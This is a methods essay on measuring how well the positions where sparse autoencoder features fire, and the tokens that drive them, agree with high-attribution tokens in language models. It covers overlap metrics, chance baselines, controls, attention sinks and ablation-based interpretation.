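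## Measuring the agreement between feature tokens and high-attribution tokens

No published study appears to have measured, across many features and prompts, how often SAE features in a language model fire on high-attribution tokens or depend on them. The closest studies each cover part of the comparison. Hong and colleagues traced SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B back to the input at seven positions but didn't check whether the contributing tokens also influenced the model's output. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* computes input scores through SAE features, but it reports how stable and concentrated the scores are, not how they relate to where the features fire. Han and colleagues compared where features fire with what drives them in an image model, but they didn't attribute the model's output to its input either.

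Researchers could make the whole comparison with existing methods. The harder part is working out how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Setting up the comparison

A researcher should choose the prompts, the output $y$, the layer, the SAE, the attribution method and $k$ before looking at any results. Each choice can change the measured agreement, so agreement found by trying combinations until the tokens match means very little.

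The study also needs a rule for selecting features. A random sample of the features that fire in the prompts shows whether features align in general, while a sample with high activation times gradient shows whether influential features do. If the rule uses data, that data should come from prompts separate from those used to measure agreement. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two rules for selecting features that respond to changes in a prompt. The rules ranked the test conditions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.986, but the feature sets they selected had an average Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union) of 0.698. Two rules can therefore give similar overall results while selecting different features.

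The sample for each prompt should include only features that fire somewhere in that prompt. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores averaged over many film reviews with the size of each feature's effect in a single review. For their linear probe, the average correlation was −0.27 when the candidates included inactive features and 0.29 when they didn't. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so any high average score for one counts as an error.

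For each prompt and feature, the researcher then computes the high-attribution tokens $H_k(y)$, the firing positions $F_i$ and the driving tokens $D_i(t)$. Each firing position has its own driving tokens, so the researcher needs to combine them into a single set to compare with $H_k(y)$. One option is to add up each token's contributions over all the firing positions and keep the $k$ tokens with the largest totals. This gives strong firings more weight, so results for individual positions are worth reporting too.

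Using the same attribution method for the feature and the output can inflate their agreement. For instance, if attention patterns are frozen, neither calculation credits a token that matters only because it directs attention. A researcher can use a different method for each, or replace the top tokens and check whether the feature and the output change.

The comparison should use single features or small groups, because the sum over all features and the reconstruction error reproduces the gradient-times-input scores automatically.

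### Four measures of agreement

Let $A$ be the set of tokens for a feature, either its firing positions or its top driving tokens, and let $H$ be the $k$ high-attribution tokens. The top-k overlap is

$$O = \frac{|A \cap H|}{k}$$

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses this measure to compare explanation methods and calls it feature agreement, where "feature" means an input such as a token. The measure always equals 1 when $k$ covers the whole input. A related problem is that a feature that fires on every token overlaps perfectly with any $H$.

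*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives stricter versions that count a shared token only if it has the same rank in both lists, the same sign, or both. Comparing signs needs an adjustment for features that lower the output. A token that makes such a feature fire more strongly should have a negative influence through it, so we would expect opposite signs.

The Jaccard index divides the shared tokens by all the tokens in either set:

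$$J = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

The Jaccard index corrects for features that fire everywhere, but it also gives low values to very selective ones. If the set $H$ of high-attribution tokens has three members and a feature fires only once, on one of them, its index is 1/3. Also reporting the share of firing positions that fall in $H$, which is 1 in this example, makes such cases visible.

Rank correlation uses the scores of all $n$ tokens. If $\delta_s$ is the difference between token $s$'s ranks in the two lists and there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

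$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_s \delta_s^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

In a long prompt, most tokens have scores close to zero, and their nearly arbitrary order can dominate the result of a rank-based measure. The measure suits driving scores better than activations, because a typical feature has zero activation at most positions, which leaves most of its ranks tied.

The share of attribution mass is the fraction of the total attribution that falls on the feature's tokens:

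$$M = \frac{\sum_{s \in A} |\phi_s|}{\sum_s |\phi_s|}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a similar ratio to measure how much of an image's attribution falls inside the relevant region. Absolute values keep positive and negative scores from cancelling in the total. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) notes that this kind of share doesn't fall when some members of the reference set receive no attribution. If a feature fires on five tokens and one of them holds 90% of the attribution, the five tokens' combined share is at least 0.9 even if the other four are irrelevant. Larger sets also tend to have larger shares.

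*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series, can normalise some of its measures for the size of the reference set. The same correction is useful for text because features differ greatly in how often they fire.

### A worked example with ten tokens

The table below gives invented scores for the prompt "The cold soup tasted awful, so we sent it", with the logit of "back" as the output. The last column sums each token's contributions to the feature over the three positions where the feature fires.

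| Position | Token | Output attribution | Feature activation | Contribution to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | cold | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | soup | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | tasted | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | awful | 3.2 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 6 | comma | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | so | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | we | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | sent | 2.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | it | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 |

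With $k = 3$, the high-attribution tokens are {2, 5, 9}, the firing positions are {6, 9, 10} and the driving tokens are {2, 5, 8}. The firing positions share only "sent" with the high-attribution tokens, while the driving tokens share "cold" and "awful".

| Measure | Firing positions | Driving tokens | Average for random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| Jaccard index | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
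| Rank correlation | −0.05 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Share of attribution mass | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.3 |

The firing positions do about as well as three random tokens on every measure. The driving tokens do clearly better on all four, but one prompt isn't enough to rule out luck. The driving tokens share two tokens with $H$. Of the 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten, 21 share exactly two with $H$ and one shares all three, so a random choice would do at least as well with probability 22/120, or about 18%.

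The general formula for a random set of $m$ tokens is

$$P(|A \cap H| \ge r) = \sum_{j \ge r} \frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{m-j}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

Testing more prompts reduces the role of luck. For sets of this size, the overlap of random tokens has a standard deviation of 0.23. Over 50 independent prompts, their average overlap would be 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.033, so an observed average of 0.4 would be three standard errors above chance. Fifty prompts from one template provide less evidence, since they may all share the same coincidence. Resampling whole documents or templates gives a safer estimate of the uncertainty. Even then, the chance average of 0.3 assumes that every token is equally likely to be in each set, which isn't true of real text.

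### Controls

Shuffling positions gives a more realistic estimate of the overlap expected by chance. The researcher moves the feature's firing positions at random, recomputes the overlap, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times to see how often the shuffled overlap reaches the observed value. If the feature fires on runs of neighbouring tokens, sliding the whole pattern along the prompt preserves the runs. The researcher can also shuffle only among tokens of the same kind, so that a firing on a comma can move only to another comma.

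A feature should also be compared with other features that fire about as often. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares firing patterns between two types of SAE and counts a feature as novel if its best match has a Jaccard index below 0.1. Equally sparse random patterns also routinely fall below that threshold, so part of the apparent novelty comes from features firing rarely.

How often a feature fires is also related to its importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) examines this relation in 20 SAEs of four types. In TopK SAEs, features that fired more often were more likely to count as causal, with a correlation of 0.74. In the other three types, the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.70 to −0.10. Comparing important and unimportant features without matching for frequency would therefore partly mean comparing common features with rare ones.

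Training SAEs on randomly initialised models tests whether the overlap depends on anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for the trained models, and automatic descriptions of their features scored similarly. Even a random transformer gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can learn features that respond to particular words.

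A researcher can check the token comparison by running the same prompts through a randomised copy of the model and recording where its SAE features fire. If these positions overlap with the trained model's high-attribution tokens as much as the trained model's own features do, the agreement may only reflect which words tend to matter. A feature for a rare noun could score well without representing anything the trained model computed.

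Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomize parts of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) fixed feature directions or activation patterns to random values. Its baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Those measures barely distinguish learned features from partly random ones, and nobody knows yet whether token overlap would do better.

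*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes two other useful controls. The first is an autoencoder with random weights and with thresholds tuned to give the normal number of active features. The second keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder directions, so each feature still fires at the same positions and is driven by the same tokens, but has another feature's effect on the output. If a study selects features by importance, the second control shows whether the selection contributes to the overlap.

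The overlap between two attribution methods gives a rough upper limit for a feature's overlap with either one. In the "capital of France" example, DePass and integrated gradients shared one of their top two tokens, an overlap of 0.5. A feature that had an overlap of 0.5 with either method would match it as well as the other method does. The limit isn't strict, because the feature might match one method's mistakes. Agreement between methods also doesn't establish that they are right, as Xie and Al-Moubayed found with scores for SAE features.

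The ceiling may be especially low for small $k$. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports tests that mask tokens in order of relevance. In these tests, LRP and gradient times input were worse at finding the few most relevant tokens than the models were when asked to pick out the important words. Results for $k = 1$ to 3 therefore need support from results at larger $k$.

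### The first token and massive activations

Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first input token, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that this can happen whether or not that token is a special marker. The token's value vectors are unusually small, so attention heads may copy little from it, and an attribution based only on attention weights can rank it far too high. The sink also tends to weaken in longer sequences, so its effect on the measured agreement varies with prompt length.

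It's better to keep the opening marker in the input and exclude its position from the token sets than to delete it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that if a model was trained with the marker always in first position, removing it eliminates the attention sink and greatly reduces the model's performance.

Attention sinks can also occur after the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when a prompt repeats one word many times, the repeats can attract about as much attention as the first token normally does. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) finds other sinks later in the input, and defines them as tokens that receive more than a chosen multiple of the average attention. A researcher can use the same rule to flag sinks, then report results with and without them. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites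 work arguing that sinks store global information that affects the output, so leaving them out entirely could discard real influence.

Attention sinks are closely linked to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the model's vectors at a few positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that these values can also distort the choice of features. They trained several SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds, and ranked each SAE's features by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction error.

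Their main measure, top-50 sharing, compares features, not tokens. It takes the 50 most important features in one SAE and counts how many have a close match anywhere in a second SAE, not just among its own top 50. Two features are a close match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows the results for five of their models and two types of SAE.

| Model | Share of variance along the main direction | Top-50 sharing, TopK | Top-50 sharing, ReLU with an activation penalty |
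|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |

Massive activations cause most of the variation in these models to lie along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. Each training run produces a different combination. Ablating one of these features disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage, which supports this explanation.

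A study that selects features by ablation could test features that are specific to one training run. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features fire almost only on the opening marker. If the attribution method also ranked the marker highly, the overlap would be high even if the features and the attribution method did not agree on any of the words in the prompt.

Leaving out the first position reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so researchers need to check each model. Delisle and Tan also excluded every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the main direction was at least 0.01. This removed at most 3.9% of the features and raised top-50 sharing to between 77.5% and 96% in the affected models.

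The exclusion also produced more useful features in a test of subject–verb agreement. The task was to change a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. Success rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most attempts still failed, so reproducible features aren't necessarily the right ones for a task. The experiments used fairly small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, so the size of the problem may differ in larger public SAEs.

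### Recency, punctuation, split words and prompt length

In the soup example, choosing the last three tokens, "we", "sent" and "it", also gives an overlap of 1/3 with the high-attribution tokens. A feature that responds to context may fire late in a prompt because only later positions come after that context. If recent words also tend to influence the next token, the feature tokens and high-attribution tokens will overlap for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. The last $k$ tokens are a useful baseline, and positions chosen for a random baseline should be about as far from the end as the feature tokens.

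Punctuation can reduce agreement under the firing reading, as the comma does in the soup example. Separate results for punctuation, function words and content words would show whether a low average comes from all features or mainly from those that fire on punctuation.

Comparing single tokens can miss a match when a word is split into several. Dooms and Wilhelm note that many common words take several tokens, and that by later layers attention has probably combined information from them. If a model splits "inedible" into "in", "ed" and "ible", a feature for the word might fire on "ible" while "ed" has the highest attribution. The researcher can fix this by treating the word as one unit, adding the attribution scores of its pieces and counting the feature as firing if it fires on any of them. The random baseline must then also move whole words rather than single tokens.

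Prompt length changes the overlap expected by chance. With $k = 3$ and three firing positions, chance overlap is 0.3 in a ten-token prompt but only 0.03 in a 100-token prompt. When both sets have $k$ tokens, subtracting chance and rescaling allows a fairer comparison:

$$O_{\text{adj}} = \frac{O - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

In the soup example, the adjusted overlap is 0.05 for the firing positions and 0.52 for the driving tokens. Another approach is to increase $k$ with text length, as *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) does when comparing explanations of text summaries. This can keep chance overlap constant, but the top 30% of a 500-token prompt is 150 tokens, many of which may have almost no influence. Reporting the adjusted overlap for several values of $k$ avoids relying on a single value.

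### How much results vary between SAEs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can divide them into different features, so a result for one feature may have no counterpart in another SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence that as few as 30% of features match between training runs for standard SAEs. They also report an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired features for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. These two measures aren't directly comparable. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features can be much less reproducible than average.

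*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traces some of the variation to features near the cutoff for firing. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features fired in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. Features that started or stopped firing accounted for most of the change in activations.

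Li then compared attribution graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds. These graphs link features in one layer to features in the next, not to input tokens. Li rewrote one SAE's features as combinations of the other's and checked how much of the first SAE's graph this recovered. The score was 0.85 when all the second SAE's features could contribute, but 0.47 when only its active features could. Restoring the inactive features closest to the cutoff, one tenth of the total, recovered 73% of the difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

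A feature can count as firing in one SAE while similar features in another fall just below the cutoff. Measuring overlap by firing positions reduces this small difference to a yes or no, so the overlap looks less stable than the underlying values. Recording how far each pre-activation is from the cutoff would show how many matches and misses are borderline.

Small changes in wording can also change which features are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives before a noun and checked which of the noun's original features stopped firing. Adding "yellow" to "shovel" should ideally add features without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They found a substantial mismatch between how much the active features changed and how much people would say the concept had changed. TopK SAEs can't always add features without removing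 any, because once $k$ features are active, a new one has to displace another.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly finds that changing a prompt's context or wrapper (the text around its content) alters the active features more than two kinds of local edit do. Studies should therefore include several paraphrases of each prompt.

Consistency between SAEs also depends on the type of token. Cho and colleagues matched single-token features between two kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B and counted the layers in which the model depended on each feature. The two SAEs' counts were within two layers of each other 93% of the time for code and maths tokens, but only 29% of the time for function words. A study that used mostly code could therefore make token agreement look far more consistent between SAEs than it would be in ordinary prose.

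To cover variation between SAEs, a study could train several with different seeds and at least two activation functions, then apply the same selection rule to each. Comparing the distribution of overlaps across whole samples avoids having to match individual features between SAEs. If the average adjusted overlap were 0.4 with one seed and 0.1 with another, adding more prompts would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve the difference.

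## Interpreting agreement and disagreement

A study can compare a feature's firing positions and driving tokens with the high-attribution tokens, and check the overlap against the controls described above. This comparison has four possible results, each with more than one explanation.

| Fires on high-attribution tokens? | Driving tokens have high attribution? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
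| Yes | Yes | The feature carries information the model uses; it only detects a word that matters in other ways; or a third cause, such as the word's rarity, produces both |
| No | Yes | Attention moved the information to a later position, where the model may or may not use it |
| Yes | No | The feature responds to the context of an important word; or the attribution for the feature is wrong |
| No | No | The feature is irrelevant to this output; a token's effects cancel; the SAE missed the relevant variable; or an attribution is wrong |

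An invented restaurant review illustrates how to tell these apart: "The soup was foul, and we left at nine. Overall, the meal was". Let $y$ be the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "wonderful". Suppose $y$ is 4, and replacing "foul" with "hot" lowers it to 0.

### When both agree

A feature can fire on "foul", and "foul" can have a high attribution score for that feature, without the feature representing negative opinion or the model using it to predict "terrible". The feature might only detect the word, while the model gets the opinion from other features. Or the feature might respond to unusual words in general. If unusual words have longer embeddings in this model, gradient times input will also tend to give them larger scores, so the feature and the attribution will agree for a reason unrelated to opinions.

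Three interventions separate these explanations. "Beige" stands for a neutral word that is as rare as "foul".

| Explanation | Ablate the feature | Put "foul" in "The referee called a foul" | Replace "foul" with "beige" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature's information about opinion | $y$ falls, say to 1.5 | The feature doesn't fire | The feature stops firing |
| The feature only detects the word | $y$ stays near 4 | The feature fires as before | The feature stops firing |
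| Rarity causes both | $y$ stays near 4 | The feature fires as before | The feature keeps firing, and "beige" gets a high score |

Computing scores for other outputs is another way to check whether a word scores high because it is rare. If the score is high only because the word's embedding is long, it should also be high for many unrelated outputs. Rarity can also reduce agreement. Dooms and Wilhelm's results suggest that SAEs dedicate features to common phrases, so a rare word may have no feature of its own.

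Ablation shows whether the model uses the feature, and moving the word shows what the feature responds to. A feature that detects a word can also carry useful information. For example, a feature could fire on every "foul", including the referee's, and ablating it could still lower $y$, because the model computes the opinion partly from the word's identity.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model predict a token from the list after a neutral prompt. In layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, one feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Yet strongly amplifying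 it made the model write "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers could evidently use the feature's information, even though it didn't make the model write "primary" itself. A low output score is therefore weak evidence that a feature only detects a word.

Layer depth also matters. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds that in early layers, the tokens a decoder direction favours often repeat the tokens that activate the feature. When they do, a match between the favoured tokens and the important words in a prompt is no evidence that the feature affects the output, so the paper measures effects by intervening.

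Ablating a feature often has only a partial effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on GPT-2 Small's vectors at the last position of IOI prompts. Some of its features fire when a particular name is the right answer. Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits, from a baseline of about 3.8, and hardly affected prompts with other answers.

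Ablating 15 such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundancy. However, this is weak evidence for redundancy because the ten most selective features correspond to ten different names, so most of the ablated features were irrelevant to any given prompt.

Munigety also reworded the prompts, for instance from "John gave a book to" to "it was John who handed a book to". The features fired only 10–20% less strongly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. A feature can thus fire almost as strongly on a reworded prompt while the model depends on it less, so researchers should repeat the ablation for each kind of prompt.

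### When only the driving tokens agree

Suppose a feature fires on the comma after "foul", and "foul" causes it to fire. Attention has moved information to the comma, but the model may not use that copy. The researcher can test this by running the version with "hot", taking the vector at the comma, and inserting it into the original run. $y$ falls, say from 4 to 2, if later layers get part of the opinion from the comma, but stays near 4 if they get it directly from "foul". Ablating the comma feature then shows how much of the fall depends on that feature.

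Tigges and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Pythia-2.8b had to predict whether one of them would feel "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. Replacing the value vectors at the words before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and replacing them only at the commas lowered it by 37%. Replacing both sets lowered it by 75%. They froze the attention weights because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas.

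The summaries mattered more when the statements were farther from the end of the prompt. In a version with full stops instead of commas, Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text after each statement about parties. With no added text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before them, and this ratio rose to 1.15 with 22 added tokens. If SAE features behave like this sentiment direction, the positions where they fire should agree less with high-attribution tokens when the important words are far from the end of the prompt.

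### When only the firing positions agree

A feature for descriptions of food might fire on "foul" because the words "soup was" come before it. If "hot" replaces "foul", the feature still fires but $y$ falls from 4 to 0. The feature doesn't distinguish between the two words, so it can't explain why they lead to different predictions.

Ablating the food feature could still lower $y$, since computing $y$ may require the information that the opinion is about the meal. If so, "soup" should have some output attribution. It may have narrowly missed the top $k$, in which case a larger $k$ would produce agreement.

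### When neither agrees

The table gives a test for each explanation of disagreement, including the one that involves the comma.

| Explanation | Intervention | Result in the soup example |
|---|---|---|
| An attribution is wrong | Replace high-scoring and low-scoring tokens | Replacing "nine", which scored highest, leaves $y$ at 4; replacing "foul" lowers it to 0 |
| Information moved to a later position | Insert the comma's vector from the "hot" version | $y$ falls to 2 |
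| The feature is irrelevant to this output | Ablate the feature, then change the output | $y$ stays at 4, but ablation affects another prediction |
| A token's effects cancel | Ablate the opposing features separately, then together | $y$ falls to 2, rises to 6, then stays at 4 |
| The SAE missed the variable | Ablate every feature that "foul" drives | $y$ hardly changes |

Testing the attributions first makes sense because replacing words takes few runs and the other explanations depend on the scores being right. The same replacements can also test which tokens drive the feature if the researcher records the feature's pre-activation.

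A feature can disagree with attribution because it is irrelevant to the prediction being measured. Suppose a feature for times of day fires on "nine" and depends only on that word, and ablating it leaves $y$ at 4. The researcher can then change the ending of the prompt to "By then the sky was" and measure the logit of "dark" minus the logit of "bright". The new ending comes after "nine", so it can't alter the feature's activation there. If ablation now changes the prediction, the feature is useful for predicting darkness but not for judging meals, and its disagreement in the restaurant review doesn't mean it is a bad feature.

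Cancellation can look similar because the token driving the features again has a low score. Suppose "left" drives one feature for walking out, which adds 2 to $y$, and another for an evening out, which subtracts 2. Ablating each feature separately reveals their opposite effects.

If ablating all the features that "foul" drives has much less effect than replacing the word with "hot", the next step is to insert the reconstruction errors from the "hot" run into the original run. If $y$ falls most of the way to 0, the errors carry the opinion, which the SAE's features do not capture. If neither intervention has much effect, the features and errors may carry the same information, or the attribution may have missed some of the features.

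### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

It's usually hard to know which variables an SAE should have found. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the IOI task because earlier research had identified the variables that GPT-2 Small needs for it. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the variables are the right answer (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first.

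They built a supervised feature for each value of each variable by averaging. For example, if $a(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$, the feature for "Mary" as the right answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a(p) \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a(p)\,]$$

Adding three such features to the average activation approximates the activation on any prompt. To change the answer from Mary to Tom inside the model, they subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Tom}}$. An earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), reports that more than 80% of the time, such edits gave the same prediction as inserting the activation from a prompt that had actually been changed. This is good evidence that the model uses these variables, which makes the supervised features a useful standard for SAEs.

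The SAEs almost entirely missed one variable, the repeated name. One attention head in GPT-2 Small represents both the right answer and the repeated name in its query at the last position, and ablating either name there changes the logit difference by about 0.5. At the best training setting, SAEs of different sizes had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 81–85% of the right answers but for only 5–10% of the repeated names. The F1 score combines how often a feature is right when it fires with how many of the relevant prompts it fires on.

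Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The supervised features for the right answer were slightly longer vectors than those for the repeated name, and they suspected that SAEs tended to capture the larger variable. As they removed a larger fraction of the right-answer features from the activations, SAEs found more of the repeated names. This supports their explanation, since the repeated names were in the activations throughout.

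Occlusion could assign high attribution to a token that no SAE feature tracks. A supervised direction can then reveal a variable that the SAE has not separated out. In the soup example, a researcher could compute this direction by subtracting the average vector for neutral reviews from the average for many negative reviews. If ablating the direction lowers $y$ but ablating the SAE features has little effect, the model uses a variable that the SAE missed.

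Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small, mostly separate group of prompts, and the groups had no clear meaning. SAEs trained with different seeds or data produced groups that were more alike than chance would predict, so overfitting isn't the only cause. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy dataset with two clusters, in which an SAE with many suitably chosen random features had a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster. Training can therefore favor splitting. They point out that the split may even describe the activations efficiently, though in a way that is awkward for people.

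When an SAE splits a variable, each fragment fires rarely and has a small average effect across prompts, so a study may discard all of them. A study can avoid this by treating the fragments as one feature and ablating whichever is active in each prompt. Word order also complicates token comparisons. Swapping "Mary" and "John" at the start of the sentence changes the order but not the set of words. A list of high-attribution tokens may contain both names, but it can't show that Mary came first.

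How much SAEs miss depends on the type of SAE. Makelov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SAEs controlled the model less successfully than supervised features. By 2025, they had found that gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly) and TopK SAEs were competitive with supervised features when trained on IOI prompts. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. The occlusion results come from one head of a small model, using SAEs with an activation penalty, so they show that occlusion can happen but not how common it is.

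### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

A feature that passes one of these tests may still fail others. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined a similar inference, that SAEs with more interpretable features are more useful for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

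They scored interpretability by how often a language model, given a description of a feature, correctly predicted whether new passages would activate it. To measure steering, they amplified features in a model as it followed instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so failing on any one gave a low score.

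The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with about 520 active features per token, it was −0.22, though that figure could easily be due to chance.

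Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Across all 90 SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features.

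That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. A percentage gain depends on the starting score, so an SAE that was already good for steering can gain little and still score higher than one that gained more. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show whether interpretable SAEs had better steering scores after selection. The first correlation is more informative, and it shows that interpretability predicts steering only weakly. Neither score measures agreement with high-attribution tokens, but the result is a reason to test interpretability, usefulness for steering and token alignment separately.

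### Whether alignment measures feature quality

The argument for treating alignment as a test of quality is that people want SAEs to explain a model's predictions. If replacing "foul" reverses a prediction but no feature carries the change, the SAE can't explain that prediction, however readable its features are. Comparing driving tokens with high-attribution tokens could expose such failures without human labels or a language model as judge. For example, it might have revealed the missing features for repeated names in the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues had to identify the task's variables before they could find this failure, and they list that requirement among their method's main limitations.

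Critics can reply that tokens are the wrong unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, discuss the argument "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." A high score for "Socrates" could reflect the particular name, the fact that it is a name, its place in the logic, or its capital letter. Features are supposed to separate these properties, but token attribution combines them. Zhang and Wang think this is less of a problem in images, where the possible meanings of a patch are usually few and closely related.

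Carefully replacing tokens can separate some of their roles. Changing both mentions of "Socrates" to "Plato" preserves the logic, while changing only the first one breaks it. If the feature and the output respond to the second edit but not the first, they probably both depend on the logical role. But the researcher has to guess which roles might matter, so the test loses much of its advantage over supervised methods.

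Trivial features can also align well. An SAE with one feature for each word in the vocabulary would have a perfectly aligned feature for every important word, yet it would add nothing to the list of words. A fair test would need to measure only what the features achieve beyond such a dictionary and confirm by ablation that the model uses them.

Another objection is that good features will often fail the alignment test because they are irrelevant to the output being studied. A feature for times of day has nothing to do with whether a reviewer thought a meal was terrible, so a study of restaurant reviews would unfairly give it a low score. Testing many kinds of output would help, as would including only features whose ablation changes the output. In the second case, ablation would already have shown that the features matter, but alignment would still add information about which words their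 influence comes from.

An average that counts every feature equally can also hide the poor quality of the few that contribute most to activation. In hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Zhang and Wang account for each feature's share of activation, but to explain an output it would be better to weight features by their measured effects, since strongly active features often have little influence.

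These replies support using alignment to find faults in a particular explanation more strongly than they support using it as a score to rank SAEs. In the soup example, the researcher can use a mismatch to decide which words to replace and which features to ablate. A ranking would also require choosing the prompts, the outputs and the weight of each feature, and different choices could change which SAE ranks first.
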